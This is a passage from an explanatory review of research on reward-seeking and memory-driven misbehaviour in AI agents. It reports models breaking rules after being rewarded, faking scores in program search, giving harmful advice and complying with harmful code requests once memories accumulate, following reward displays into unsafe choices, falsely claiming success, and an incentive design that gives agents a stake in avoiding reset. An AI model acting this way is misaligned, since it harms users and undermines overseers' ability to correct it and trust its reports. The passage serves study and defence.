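The models in Roth and colleagues' experiment had to find the exploit, but Han, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, offered it openly and measured how experience changed the choice. They wrote 16 role-playing situations, each with a rule that put the agent at a disadvantage, such as a baker having to buy flour only from Store A although Store B was cheaper. After each choice, the agent received a reward, which was higher if it had broken the rule. It saw its full history of choices and outcomes before choosing again.

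The experiment used two small models and 64 prompts over six rounds. Some versions had extra training to follow the rules, using either DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each version broke the rule in the first round, when its history was empty, and in the last round.

| Model | No extra training | DPO | GRPO |
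|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2% → 57.8% | 29.7% → 43.8% | 23.4% → 46.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0% → 73.4% | 18.8% → 45.3% | 7.8% → 20.3% |

Every version broke the rule more often by the end. For Qwen with GRPO, most of the rise came between the first and second rounds, from 23.4% to 40.6%. Han and colleagues conclude that training gives only fragile protection. That fits the Qwen results, but Llama with GRPO still broke the rule less often after six rounds than untrained Llama did in its first round.

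The first round is a baseline without memory. The experiment has no comparison with a history of the same length in which following the rule earned more. That comparison would show whether the history's content or its mere presence caused the change. The rules were also morally neutral by design, so a model that learned to buy cheaper flour has not necessarily become more willing to cause harm.

A second experiment tested costly caution directly. Qwen3-8B could solve mathematics problems by reasoning, at a cost of 1, or with a more accurate tool, at a cost of 3. Before the hard problems, it worked through one to four easy ones that it could usually solve without the tool. As the number of easy problems rose from one to four, tool use fell from 8% to between 0% and 2%. The GRPO version's accuracy on hard problems rose from 83% to 92%, then dropped to 54%.

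Han and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the lost tool use and partly to shallow habits learned on easy problems. The habits probably matter more, because if the model originally used the tool on only 8% of hard problems, giving it up can explain at most 8 points of the 29-point drop from 83% to 54%. The example still shows how a precaution can fade when no recent case has needed it.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a real memory system in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They gave agents a memory of past actions and the feedback each had received, then a new request. They wrote 40 of these cases, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In customer service, the agent's records linked refunds with high ratings, and it began to offer refunds that nobody had requested. In a medical case, an agent whose records linked reassurance with better feedback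 advised a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply.

Across seven models, this kind of behaviour never occurred without memory. With memory, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. Of the three papers, this one has the clearest comparison of behaviour with and without memory, and it leaves little doubt that the memories caused the behaviour. But Shao and colleagues wrote the memories by hand to contain a misleading pattern, so the 60% figure does not measure how often an agent would acquire such a pattern by itself.

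They also ran a customer-service agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B, for 100 rounds with a memory that it filled itself. Every ten rounds they gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour stayed stable, then suddenly got much worse at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating between rounds 50 and 60.

A single success may therefore have been enough, although this was one simulation with ten requests per test. Deleting that memory and rerunning the test would check this directly. A reviewer can do this only if each memory carries a record of where it came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, lists such provenance tags, audits and the ability to undo an update among the safeguards that designers underuse.

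Memories can also make an agent less cautious without containing an exploit. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarise strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs, then asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without memory to 54.4% with the strategies in its context, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A reviewer should therefore test refusals as well as planted exploits.

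### Why the learner repeats the exploit

Repetition has at least three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies:

- *Retained knowledge.* The learner would have used the exploit from the start if it had known about it. Memory has told it where the file is.
- *Imitation.* The learner copies what it did in similar situations, whatever that earned.
- *Pursuit of reward.* The learner uses the exploit because it expects to be paid more for it.

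The reviewer can distinguish these explanations with two separate changes to the memory. In one, the reviewer keeps the past games in which the learner opened the file but sets their rewards to zero. In the other, the reviewer removes the past games and leaves only a note with the file's location and the fact that opening it earns reward. The table lists the results expected under each explanation.

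| Explanation | Past exploits kept, rewards set to zero | Past games removed, note kept |
|---|---|---|
| Retained knowledge | Exploitation continues | Exploitation continues |
| Imitation | Exploitation continues | Exploitation falls |
| Pursuit of reward | Exploitation falls | Exploitation continues |

A real learner may do some of each, so the size of each drop matters. The edits can also mislead, because a model may interpret a note about the file as permission to open it, or a zero as disapproval. Testing the note with and without the payoff would help separate knowledge from the expectation of reward.

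None of the three papers ran both controls, but each has relevant evidence. Roth and colleagues varied how well the answer file was hidden in single games of Wordle. At the easiest level, where the instructions gave the file's location, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened it in every run. They never opened it at the five harder levels. Knowing the location was enough for these two models to open the file, even without past exploits to imitate. A model that has already found the file is in much the same position, because it also knows the location.

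There is also evidence for imitation. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that when an agent retrieves a record of a similar task, its new output tends to resemble the old one. Agents copied mistakes too, which a learner that only pursued reward would have no reason to do. Shao and colleagues told their agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves, which reduced the average rate of unsafe behaviour in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. The instruction did not change what the agents knew or which actions had been rewarded, so uncritical copying probably accounted for part of the unsafe behaviour.

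But past payoffs also matter, as Han and colleagues showed in a game with eight agents. In each round, every agent chose whether to collude, and colluding raised an agent's payoff only if enough others also colluded. All the agents saw the results. Collusion spread when two or four colluders were enough. When six or eight were needed, early attempts usually failed, and collusion often fell almost to zero by the third round, whereas pure imitation would have kept it going.

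In the same game, most agents colluded again after one success. With a threshold of four, GRPO-trained agents colluded 35.7% of the time in the first round. In groups where collusion succeeded, every agent colluded in the second round. Part of this increase is a selection effect, because groups that succeed contain more willing colluders from the start, and part is a sensible response to what the other agents just did. The result shows that agents respond to payoffs, but not that they value reward for its own sake. Testing whether they do requires agents that can see their own score or balance.

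### When one false score chooses the parents

An exploit can also spread when the model itself has no memory. In program search, a language model writes a program, an evaluator scores it, and the search stores it in an archive. The search then picks high-scoring programs as parents for the model to edit into the next candidates. The archive acts as the memory, and the rule for choosing parents works much like a goal selector that favours whatever has scored best.

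Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, warn that one falsely high score can dominate this choice. Their search divided the archive into groups of at most five programs and took 70% of each group's parents from its top fifth, which is a single program in a group of five. A program with an absurdly high score would therefore supply 70% of its group's parents until another program scored higher. It could also spread to neighbouring groups, because the search regularly copied the best programs to them.

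*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of spread in 600 runs across five tasks. In one task, a program had to schedule 300 transactions as efficiently as possible. The highest-scoring program appeared to be about five times as good as the best of many independently written programs, but it had scheduled only three transactions. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced.

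Such runs were rare. In the scheduling task, an exploit won in 3 of 120 runs. But people who use program search usually keep the best result from many runs, which makes a rare exploit much more likely to matter. If each run has a 2.5% chance of ending in an exploit, 40 runs have a 64% chance of producing at least one. When Oved and colleagues reran the programs and counted only those that scheduled every transaction, the fivefold advantage shrank to 2%. They found no exploits in two tasks whose evaluators checked the programs' output.

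Rerunning a program does not always catch an exploit. In another task, programs planned how to send data across a network, and some entered false prices for the connections. The simulator accepted those prices, so a rerun gave the same false result. Oved and colleagues caught these programs only by comparing their plans with the real network. The check therefore has to use information that the scorer does not take from the program.

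Ishibashi and colleagues had a separate agent read each program's code after the evaluator scored it and decide whether the program solved the problem or exploited the scoring. Only programs that passed this check could become parents. The task was to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii, and the best human result was 2.634. The table gives the results for agents that could not consult the archive themselves, with two runs per condition.

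| Model writing the programs | Check | Highest score recorded | Best valid score | Programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Off | More than 10¹⁰ | 2.63599 | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | On | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Off | 2.63586 | 2.63586 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | On | 2.62721 | 2.62721 | 0% |

The check kept the absurd scores out, even though the checking agent used the weaker of the two models. It flagged 16.6% of the programs that GPT-5.2-Codex wrote when it could consult the archive. The weaker model produced no exploits, so checking its programs only used up part of the budget and slightly lowered its score.

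Ishibashi and colleagues write that the check improved the stronger model's results, but that model's best valid score was the same with and without the check. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a check can keep programs with false scores from becoming parents, but it doesn't yet show that this leads to better honest programs. A simple limit would also have removed the absurd scores, and the researchers applied one to the runs without a check, discarding every score above 3 before reporting the best. Such a limit cannot catch an exploit with a believable score, and nobody measured how many of those the checking agent missed.

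*Frontis-MA1* (2026) puts the check even earlier. During training, its small models learned to shuffle a sample answer file and submit it as their solution. A judge now looks for such tricks before the code runs, and flagged programs get a reward of −0.5 without being run. Only programs with positive rewards can become parents for improvement or combination, but the system also picks programs with zero or negative rewards for debugging. If flagged programs enter the database, they could still have descendants this way, so a reviewer should check every path by which an old entry can influence a new one.

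A search can lose legitimate solutions as well as keep exploits. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for better rules for what a language model should drop from its short-term store. The top-scoring program had changed code it was supposed to leave alone. The researchers discarded it and reported a program from 191 steps earlier, which the search had not retained. Keeping a full log outside the archive makes this kind of recovery possible.

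### Whether safety-relevant memories disappear first

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng et al., 2026) claims that agents gradually forget safety-relevant memories while keeping those that improve performance. Its argument is that a rule such as "do not run a user's code outside a sandbox" rarely helps complete a typical task. A system that ranks memories by their contribution to success will therefore give the rule a low score and eventually drop it, leaving no record in the agent's memory that the rule existed.

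The argument is sound for a gate that chooses what to store by reward, for the same reason that the robot's gate discarded slow trips. But the claim has little support as a description of existing agents. Lin and colleagues cite Shao and colleagues, who measured how agents behaved but not which memories they lost. The coding agent in that experiment refused almost every harmful request when it had no memory, so it had no safety memories to lose. Its caution came from the model's training, so protecting old safety memories would not have stopped new memories from weakening it.

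When an agent's working text grows too long, its software replaces the text with a summary. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) measured what was lost when Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised 20 real sets of instructions for agents, using the summarising prompt from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Although the prompt asked the model to keep safety rules, only 53% survived one round of summarising, and 10% survived five.

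Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the software as summarising rules and ordinary notes at the same rate, so these losses, though severe, are not evidence of preferential forgetting. Summarising damages rules more because a small change in wording can make them useless. A note that a patient has "some allergies" is still a fair summary, but it no longer tells an agent to avoid penicillin. Software that identified the rules and copied them unchanged kept 96% of them over five rounds.

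*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that repeatedly rewriting memories dropped useful details and introduced false rules, even when the original experiences included correct solutions. An agent that has lost a safety rule may therefore have lost many other memories too, so counting missing safety rules is not enough to show a bias against safety.

A reviewer can test for such a bias by adding pairs of entries to the learner's memory, each pair containing a safety rule and a performance tip of the same length and age. The learner then works through ordinary tasks while its gate and summarising software run as usual. If 60% of the tips survive but only 30% of the rules, the system is more likely to forget safety rules than tips, whereas a 30% survival rate for both would suggest that it forgets too much in general. The reviewer should count a rule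 as surviving only if its wording still forbids the same actions.

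## Testing whether the total steers the choice of goals

To find out whether a learner has made its running total a goal, a reviewer can change what the learner sees of the total while its task stays the same. Suppose the recycling robot has a panel that shows its total and lists what adds to it, and staff have told the robot to clean the dirtiest room first. The reviewer puts it in the same situations under four conditions:

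- *Shown.* According to the panel, only cans from the canteen add to the total.
- *Rewritten.* According to the panel, only cans from the workshop add to it.
- *Hidden.* The panel is off.
- *Larger total.* The panel lists the same payments as in the first condition but shows 4,000 cans instead of 400.

If the robot goes wherever the panel offers payment, even when the other room is dirtier, the total has become a goal. The size of the effect is

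display gap = (share of trips to the canteen when the panel pays for the canteen) − (share of trips to the canteen when it pays for the workshop).

The gap is 0 for a robot that ignores the panel and 100 percentage points for one that always follows it. With 100 trips in each condition, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 14 points. The hidden condition shows where the robot would have gone anyway.

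A robot that seeks future reward should ignore the larger total, because the total records only past reward. If its choices change, it probably predicts that the amount itself will lead to some benefit, such as a bigger budget.

The goal selector follows the stored credits by design. To test whether the learner's planner would do the same, the reviewer has to bypass the selector and let the planner choose the room. If the robot's memories include the reward for each trip, the reviewer has to blank those rewards as well as turn off the panel, because the robot could otherwise look up which trips were rewarded.

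The robot might also follow the panel because it interprets the list as what staff want, so the instructions should make clear that the panel does not change the job. It also helps to add a condition in which cans from the canteen *reduce* the total. A robot that goes to whichever room the panel names will still go to the canteen, while one that is trying to increase the total will avoid it.

This test can detect reward-seeking that a count of exploits would miss. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that could rig its code to pass some tests but decides not to because a grader would probably notice. The model does what its designer wanted, but it is still seeking reward.

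### A display that pays for the wrong action

*Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) reports a test of this kind on language models in a synthetic sandbox called MoneyWorld. Che and Wu found that reinforcement learning can make a model chase a payoff shown on a display at the expense of its real task, and that the model keeps following the display when they rewrite it. The detailed figures below come from *Why Letting an AI Watch Its Own Scoreboard Can Quietly Overwrite Its Safety* (2026), an AI-generated podcast episode about the paper, so they are less reliable than the paper's own.

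In each MoneyWorld scenario, the model has a job, a task and a menu of actions. Every action has two hidden numbers. One is the money it earns, which is the reward in training. The other is its true quality, which Che and Wu used only to measure the results. The actions that earn the most money are of low quality.

In the first version, the wording of the menu revealed which action paid best. Che and Wu trained some models with a display of their earnings, some with a display of random figures, and some with no display. All of them learned to pursue money, and the average quality of their actions fell from about 8.5 to 3. The display made no measurable difference, and editing the balance on it did not change what the models chose. This held for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

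In the second version, each scenario rewarded one style of action, such as speed or pleasing the user. The style varied between scenarios, and a model could find out which one was rewarded only by reading the display. The matching action earned a reward of about 14 and an honest action about 4, while guessing among the other actions earned less than 3 on average. Models trained with the display picked the matching action in 97–100% of new cases, including in kinds of work they had not trained on. When Che and Wu rewrote the display, the models' choices changed to match, and when they hid it, the rate fell to about 10%. Models trained with a hidden or random display kept choosing the honest action.

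The two versions differ in how much reward the display can add:

value of reading = (average reward of the best choice with the display) − (average reward of the best choice without it).

Training can reinforce the habit of reading a display only if reading it brings extra reward. In the first version, the extra reward was zero, because the menu already contained the answer. In the second, it was 14 − 4, or 10. When Che and Wu increased the extra reward in steps, the share of models' choices that followed the display rose gradually from about zero to nearly all.

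A reviewer can do the same calculation for a design on paper. If the canteen always gives the robot a reward of 10 and the workshop always gives 15, the robot soon learns to prefer the workshop, and a panel adds nothing. But suppose that each morning one of the two rooms, picked at random, gives 20 and the other gives 5. The robot averages 20 per trip if it reads the panel and 12.5 if it doesn't, so the value of reading is 7.5 per trip.

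By this measure, showing the learner a single running total is less dangerous than showing it a list of what currently earns reward. Knowing how much reward it has accumulated usually does little to help the learner predict which action will earn reward next. Separate totals for each goal are more informative. However, the calculation covers only habits that training might create, so it is not evidence that a planner designed to increase its total is safe.

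### Safe choices that vanish and return

Che and Wu then tested whether the habit could override a model's safety training. They trained models on tasks such as tutoring and sales, with no safety content, then gave them decisions in areas such as hiring and healthcare. Each decision offered one safe action and several unsafe ones, and the display named an unsafe style that earned reward. The trained models chose an unsafe action every time with the display on and the safe one every time with it off. In one healthcare decision, the original model sent the patient's case for review, while the trained model marked it as low priority to clear the queue.

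In another test, the safe action kept its normal reward, but one unsafe action earned about three times as much. Models with the money training chose the unsafe action in all three runs when the display showed this larger reward, and in none of three when the display was hidden. The training made this choice more consistent, since models without it chose the unsafe action in only one of three runs with the reward displayed, or two in a longer test.

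Hiding the display during risky decisions brought the safe choices back, but restoring it returned the rate of unsafe choices to 100%. Hiding the display had not removed the habit, so a designer relying on this method would have to use it in every risky decision for as long as the model was in use.

Ordinary training would probably produce weaker effects. The clearest results came from a method that scored every available action, including ones the model had not chosen. When the models learned only from their own choices, as in normal reinforcement learning, the effect was complete on the safety decisions, but the models followed the display in only about 77–83% of new cases without safety content. At least one model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen, showed no effect until Che and Wu changed its training settings. Every decision was also a single choice from a menu, whereas a working agent takes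 many steps.

The models may have learned to pick the action that matches the display rather than to pursue money, since both would have earned the same reward in training. A display on which the matching action loses money would separate the two explanations. The difference matters for predicting what the model would do elsewhere, but in both cases whoever controls the display controls the model's choices. A learner that can write to its own reward record could have that control itself.

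### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A capable model may notice that someone has edited its display and then behave as it thinks the tester wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.5 recognised that a conflict between the user and the grader (the automated process that scores a model's answers) was a test, and sided with the user.

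They avoided this problem by changing the model's beliefs through training instead of the prompt. They wrote two sets of documents about what the model's grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership values honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. They trained one copy of the model on each set and gave both copies the same tasks. Any difference in the copies' behavior comes from the documents, and its direction shows whose preference influences the model more.

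Højmark and colleagues tested checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the job. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, in about 300 trials per figure.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
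|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often before it saw any of the documents, so the 87% does not mean the documents made it dishonest. The 9% is more informative, because the model became honest when it believed its grader wanted honesty, even though the same documents described a leadership that preferred a finished task.

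The same pattern appeared with harmless preferences, such as whether code should use double quotes. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model followed the grader's preferences more as training went on. When the documents described conflicting preferences from two parties other than the grader, the results changed little over training. If the model had been growing more likely to obey any document, these results would have changed as well. Teaching another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

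The effect does not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov) trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on coding tasks that allowed cheating, and both models then sought reward more often than before. The results may differ because of the number of tasks on which a model can gain reward by cheating, the amount of training, or the model itself.

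For a reward-accumulating learner, the two sets of documents would describe opposite rules for what adds to the running total. This method takes more work than editing a panel and requires access to the model's parameters, but it works when the learner has information about its total without a display of it, and when the learner would detect that a display had been edited.

Neither test can show why the learner pursues reward. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may seek its grader's approval as an end in itself or to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Both kinds of model follow the grader while it is watching, but the second kind has no reason to do so once the grader can no longer affect its aims.

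### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training might make reward-seeking more common because working out what the grader rewards can help on every task, while most other tricks help on only a few. For example, suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, and the model initially thinks about its grader in 1% of them. That habit can then earn up to 100 rewards. If the attempts are split evenly across 10 tasks, a trick that works on only one task can earn up to 1,000 rewards, but with 1,000 tasks it can earn at most 10. The general habit can therefore earn more than any single-task trick once there are more than 100 tasks. If the habit starts out ten times rarer, that threshold rises to 1,000 tasks.

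*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a mathematical toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers checked the framework's accounting on several kinds of reinforcement learning. A direct test of the prediction would vary the number of tasks while keeping the amount of training fixed.

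If the prediction is right, a self-directed learner is more exposed than most because it sets its own goals and so may face a very wide range of tasks, with the running total one of the few things they share. The theory applies directly only if the model's parameters keep changing while it runs. In a learner with fixed parameters, a stored tip such as "find out what adds to the total" might spread through memory in a similar way because it would help with any goal, but this is speculation.

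Reward is also only one of several goals that a learner could pursue and do equally well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of such motives and argues that there is no special reason to think reward-seeking is the most likely of them, though it stresses that none is certain to arise. A learner that ignores its total might still pursue its budget or its own continued use. The reviewer can repeat the display test for each of these, for instance by changing what earns budget while leaving the total alone.

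### An agent whose record earns it authority

Some designers want an agent's record to steer its behavior. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes PAIR, a software layer that turns an agent's verified performance into budget and permissions. PAIR is for personal assistants that keep the same memory and accounts for months. Su compares it to a job with a salary, bonuses and promotions, and says the design does not assume that the agent has feelings.

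PAIR reviews the agent after every batch of tasks (100 in Su's simulation) and updates its reputation:

new reputation = (1 − η) × old reputation + η × score.

The score lies between 0 and 1 and combines verified success, speed, cost and audit results. Reputation is a moving average of these scores, like the one in MemRL, and η (eta) sets how much the latest review counts. Reputation therefore fades unless the agent keeps scoring well. Suppose η is 0.2 and an agent starts at 0.5 and scores 0.9 every time. Its reputation passes 0.7 at the fourth review and 0.8 at the seventh. A score of zero at the eighth would cut it from 0.82 to 0.65.

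Reputation helps determine what the agent may do:

| Level | What the agent may do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read files, mail and calendar | Nothing |
| 1 | Write drafts | One verified review cycle |
| 2 | Send messages and invitations | Reputation of at least 0.7 and no incidents |
| 3 | Run code, change its workspace, call paid services | Reputation of at least 0.8 and a budget reserve |
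| 4 | Spend money, sign, delete, contact third parties | A person's approval for each action |

Other parts of the record do accumulate. PAIR counts completed review cycles as tenure and withholds some of the agent's allocation until its tenure is long enough. The agent also has an identity score, which measures how much of its future allocation depends on its surviving in its present form. This score drops to zero if staff reset the agent. Su designed it this way so that the agent would have a future it could lose.

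Su's persistence theorem explains why. Suppose the agent can make a high or a low effort, and nobody can see which. Let w be the bonus for a verified success and s the chance that someone checks the result. Let p_H and p_L be the chances of success with high and low effort, and c_H and c_L the costs of making that effort. The agent's average gain per task is

u_H = w × s × p_H − c_H with high effort, and

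u_L = w × s × p_L − c_L with low effort.

If u_H is at least as large as u_L, the agent works hard anyway. Otherwise it needs a further reason, so staff threaten to end the bonuses for good after a verified failure. According to the theorem, high effort is then the better choice if the discount factor γ is at least

(u_L − u_H) / u_L.

Suppose the bonus is 10 and the chance of a check is 80%. High effort succeeds 90% of the time and subtracts 4 from the reward, while low effort succeeds 60% of the time and subtracts 1. The agent then gains an average of 3.2 per task with high effort and 3.8 with low effort, so γ has to be at least 0.6/3.8, or about 0.16.

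This threshold is too low, because the proof treats low effort as certain to end the bonuses and high effort as certain not to. In the example, low effort fails on 40% of tasks and staff check 80% of results, so only 32% of low-effort attempts lead to a verified failure. So do 8% of high-effort attempts. If V is the value to the agent of working hard from now on, then

V = 3.2 + γ × 0.92 × V,

while making a low effort once and working hard afterwards is worth 3.8 + γ × 0.68 × V. The two are equal when γ is about 0.45. A designer who relied on the published formula would expect the threat to work on agents that are in fact too short-sighted for it.

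### Where the fall in gaming comes from

Su tested the design in a simulation with 3,000 tasks per run and 20 runs for each version. The simulated agent was a set of equations, not a language model. In the main result, the gaming rate fell from 0.333 under a fixed prompt to 0.115 under PAIR.

Su defines the gaming rate as the share of claimed successes that are false. But the published rates equal the claimed success rate minus the true success rate, so they appear to be false claims as a share of all tasks. Dividing them by the failure rate gives the last column of this table, which shows the share of failures that were claimed as successes.

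| Version | Tasks completed | Gaming rate | Failures that passed as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 54.4% | 0.333 | 73% |
| Bonus for claimed success | 54.7% | 0.333 | 74% |
| Bonus for verified success | 63.2% | 0.148 | 40% |
| PAIR | 81.1% | 0.115 | 61% |

If failures had passed as successes 73% of the time under PAIR too, its gaming rate would have been about 0.138. So about nine-tenths of the fall happened because the agent failed less often and had fewer failures to lie about. PAIR gave it stronger models and more authority for hard tasks. When Su removed verification from PAIR, gaming rose only to 0.137, which supports this reading. The simpler design with a verified bonus, which checked every task, was better at stopping lies after a failure.

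Su also states a limit on gaming. If several independent checks catch a false claim with probabilities s₁, s₂ and so on, the gaming rate cannot exceed

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

Three checks that each catch half of all false claims would give a limit of 12.5%.

An agent that always lies breaks this limit. Suppose it does no work but claims success on 100 tasks, and the checks catch 90 of these false claims. The simulation cancels those 90 and records them as failures. The remaining ten are all false, so the gaming rate by Su's definition is 100%, although the limit is 10%.

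The problem is not confined to such an extreme agent. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its tasks and claims success on all of them, and the checks together catch a share s of false claims, the false share of the surviving claims is

(1 − p)(1 − s) / [p + (1 − p)(1 − s)].

This is above 1 − s whenever p is less than s/(1 + s). With 90% detection, the limit fails for any agent of this kind that completes fewer than about 47% of its tasks. The product gives the chance that a particular false claim survives, but only if the checks are independent. Two checks that read the same log may not be, because both may miss the same false claim.

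Cancelling a false claim does not discourage the next one, because the agent ends up no worse off than if it had admitted the failure. If 90% of false claims are detected, a penalty of more than a ninth of the bonus would make lying worse for the agent, on average, than admitting failure.

### What a reset costs the agent

Su acknowledges that anything that makes continued operation valuable to an agent also makes termination a loss for it, and that a capable agent could learn to protect its future. In the worked example, if γ is 0.9, V is about 18.6, so the agent would lose almost six times what it gains from a task if it were reset before the next one. If the prospect of losing future bonuses motivates the agent to work, it also gives the agent a reason to avoid a reset.

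Su's answer relies on the structure of PAIR. New agents have little authority, so early mistakes do little damage. Audits use several independent checks instead of relying on the agent's own report. Payment depends on verified results in the world, never on what the agent says about its internal state. Staff can reset the agent at any time without negotiating with it, and the system logs each reset. Su adds that designers should also explicitly require the agent to accept correction, and admits that PAIR cannot help if staff are measuring the wrong thing.

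Low starting authority offers protection, but that protection is strongest when the agent has the least to lose. By the time an agent can run code and change its workspace, it has tenure and deferred rewards, so it would lose the most in a reset. Making resets easy for staff does not reduce that loss. Su also writes that PAIR's record can be kept in the same store as the agent's memory. Unless separate permissions protect it, an agent with level 3 authority might be able to edit the record used to decide its future.

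The simulation gives little reason to take this risk. Removing tenure and the value of continued operation changed the return on resources by 0.1%, and the gaming rate stayed at 0.115. Su explains that checks and bonuses already made effort worthwhile, so the theorem's threshold was zero. Su adds that continuity would matter more where verification is weak. That may be true, but staff would also be least likely to notice an agent protecting itself under those conditions. The simulator also gives only the PAIR agent a built-in preference for effort, which accounts for part of the sustained effort Su reports. A designer could keep the verified bonus and the authority ladder and leave out the reward for surviving.

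### Why talk of bonuses changed nothing

Su also had two real language models do 60 tasks with checkable answers, such as finding a free slot in several calendars. Some prompts were neutral, while others told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. With the same model and budget, the success rate was 90.0% with the neutral prompt and 86.7% with the one about incentives. If the prompts made no difference, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance more often than not (p = 0.62). Su concludes that mentioning incentives in a prompt has no effect unless it changes what the agent can do or receive.

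In MoneyWorld, by contrast, text on a display determined nearly everything the models did. Training accounts for much of the difference. Che and Wu's models had learned over thousands of rewards to read the display, while nothing suggests that Su's models were ever rewarded for believing a message about bonuses. The MoneyWorld models trained with a hidden or random display also ignored it, which fits Su's result.

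The prompts also carried different information. Su's message did not identify which answer would earn the bonus, so reading it had zero value. Su also asked for exactly what the task required. A model would have tried to find the free slot however much weight it gave the bonus, so the experiment could detect extra effort but not a change of goal.

It was not very sensitive to effort either. The models solved every task in three of the four categories, so only the 15 scheduling tasks could show a difference. They solved 9 of these with the neutral prompt and 8 with the persuasive one.

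So Su's result does not show that an agent can safely see its own record. PAIR puts the agent's tenure, budget, next review, bonus terms and authority level into its context before each task. This is harmless if the model has never learned to use such information and has nothing to gain from it, but PAIR deliberately makes the information useful. If the developer later trains the model on logs from its work, the training will resemble MoneyWorld's. Even without training, the models in Han and colleagues' experiment broke more rules after seeing that breaking them had brought gains. The display test therefore needs repeating after any training with the record in view, and once the agent has built up its own history.

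### Reward now or reward later

How dangerous a reward-seeking learner is depends partly on how far ahead it seeks reward. Training usually divides a learner's work into episodes, each of which ends in a score. (An episode here is a whole stretch of work, such as one of the robot's shifts, not a single stored memory.) The classic reward-seeker, as Redwood Research describes it, wants reward on the current episode. It may cheat before the shift ends, but it has no reason to make sacrifices for the next shift or to care whether someone resets it in between. A learner that seeks reward across episodes has reason to do both. It might behave well for months to gain authority that it could use later.

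Ordinary training favours the short-term kind. Suppose the robot can give up 5 cans at the end of a shift to service its motor, and will then collect 20 more on the next shift. If training credits each action only with reward from the same shift, servicing the motor counts as a loss of 5, and the robot learns not to do it. Servicing the motor counts as a gain of 15 if training instead credits actions with the growth of the total over many shifts.

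Whether a running total favours seeking reward across episodes depends on what uses it. The gate and selector in the basic loop carry past rewards from one shift to the next, but they do not encourage the robot to invest. They credit the 20 extra cans to whichever goal the robot was pursuing when it collected them, and give no credit to servicing the motor. A planner that tries to increase the total does have a reason to invest, because cans collected tomorrow add to the same total as cans collected today. The total also favours seeking reward across episodes when training rewards its long-term growth.

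PAIR's tenure and deferred pay work only on agents that value future reward. An agent that cares only about the current task has γ = 0, so the threat of losing future bonuses has no effect on it. The agents PAIR works on therefore also have a reason to resist a reset.

There is little evidence so far that models seek reward across episodes. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) mentions a study of reward-seeking models that found no sign of this or of a general drive for self-preservation. But the result may not carry over to an agent that keeps one score for months, because it has more to gain from such behaviour than a model whose score resets with each task.

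A reviewer can test whether the total steers the robot's choices by offering it, in a simulation, either 5 cans now or 20 on the next shift. The total carries over between shifts in half of the trials and returns to zero in the other half. In both cases, the reviewer tells the robot that staff have no preference, and the robot keeps its other memories. If it waits for the 20 cans only when the total carries over, the total is causing it to wait. In a second test, the robot learns that staff will reset its total tonight unless it gives up 5 cans. A robot will give up the 5 cans if it wants to protect a total of 400, but not if it cares only about the current shift.

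## Changing how reward accumulates

A designer can try to prevent runaway feedback by changing how the total is calculated, which signals feed it, or what the learner's planner tries to achieve. The easiest change is to give the goal selector each goal's average reward instead of the sum, because an average does not grow with repetition. But some designers will want to keep a total, and averaging does not address exploits or tampering.

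### Forgetting old credit

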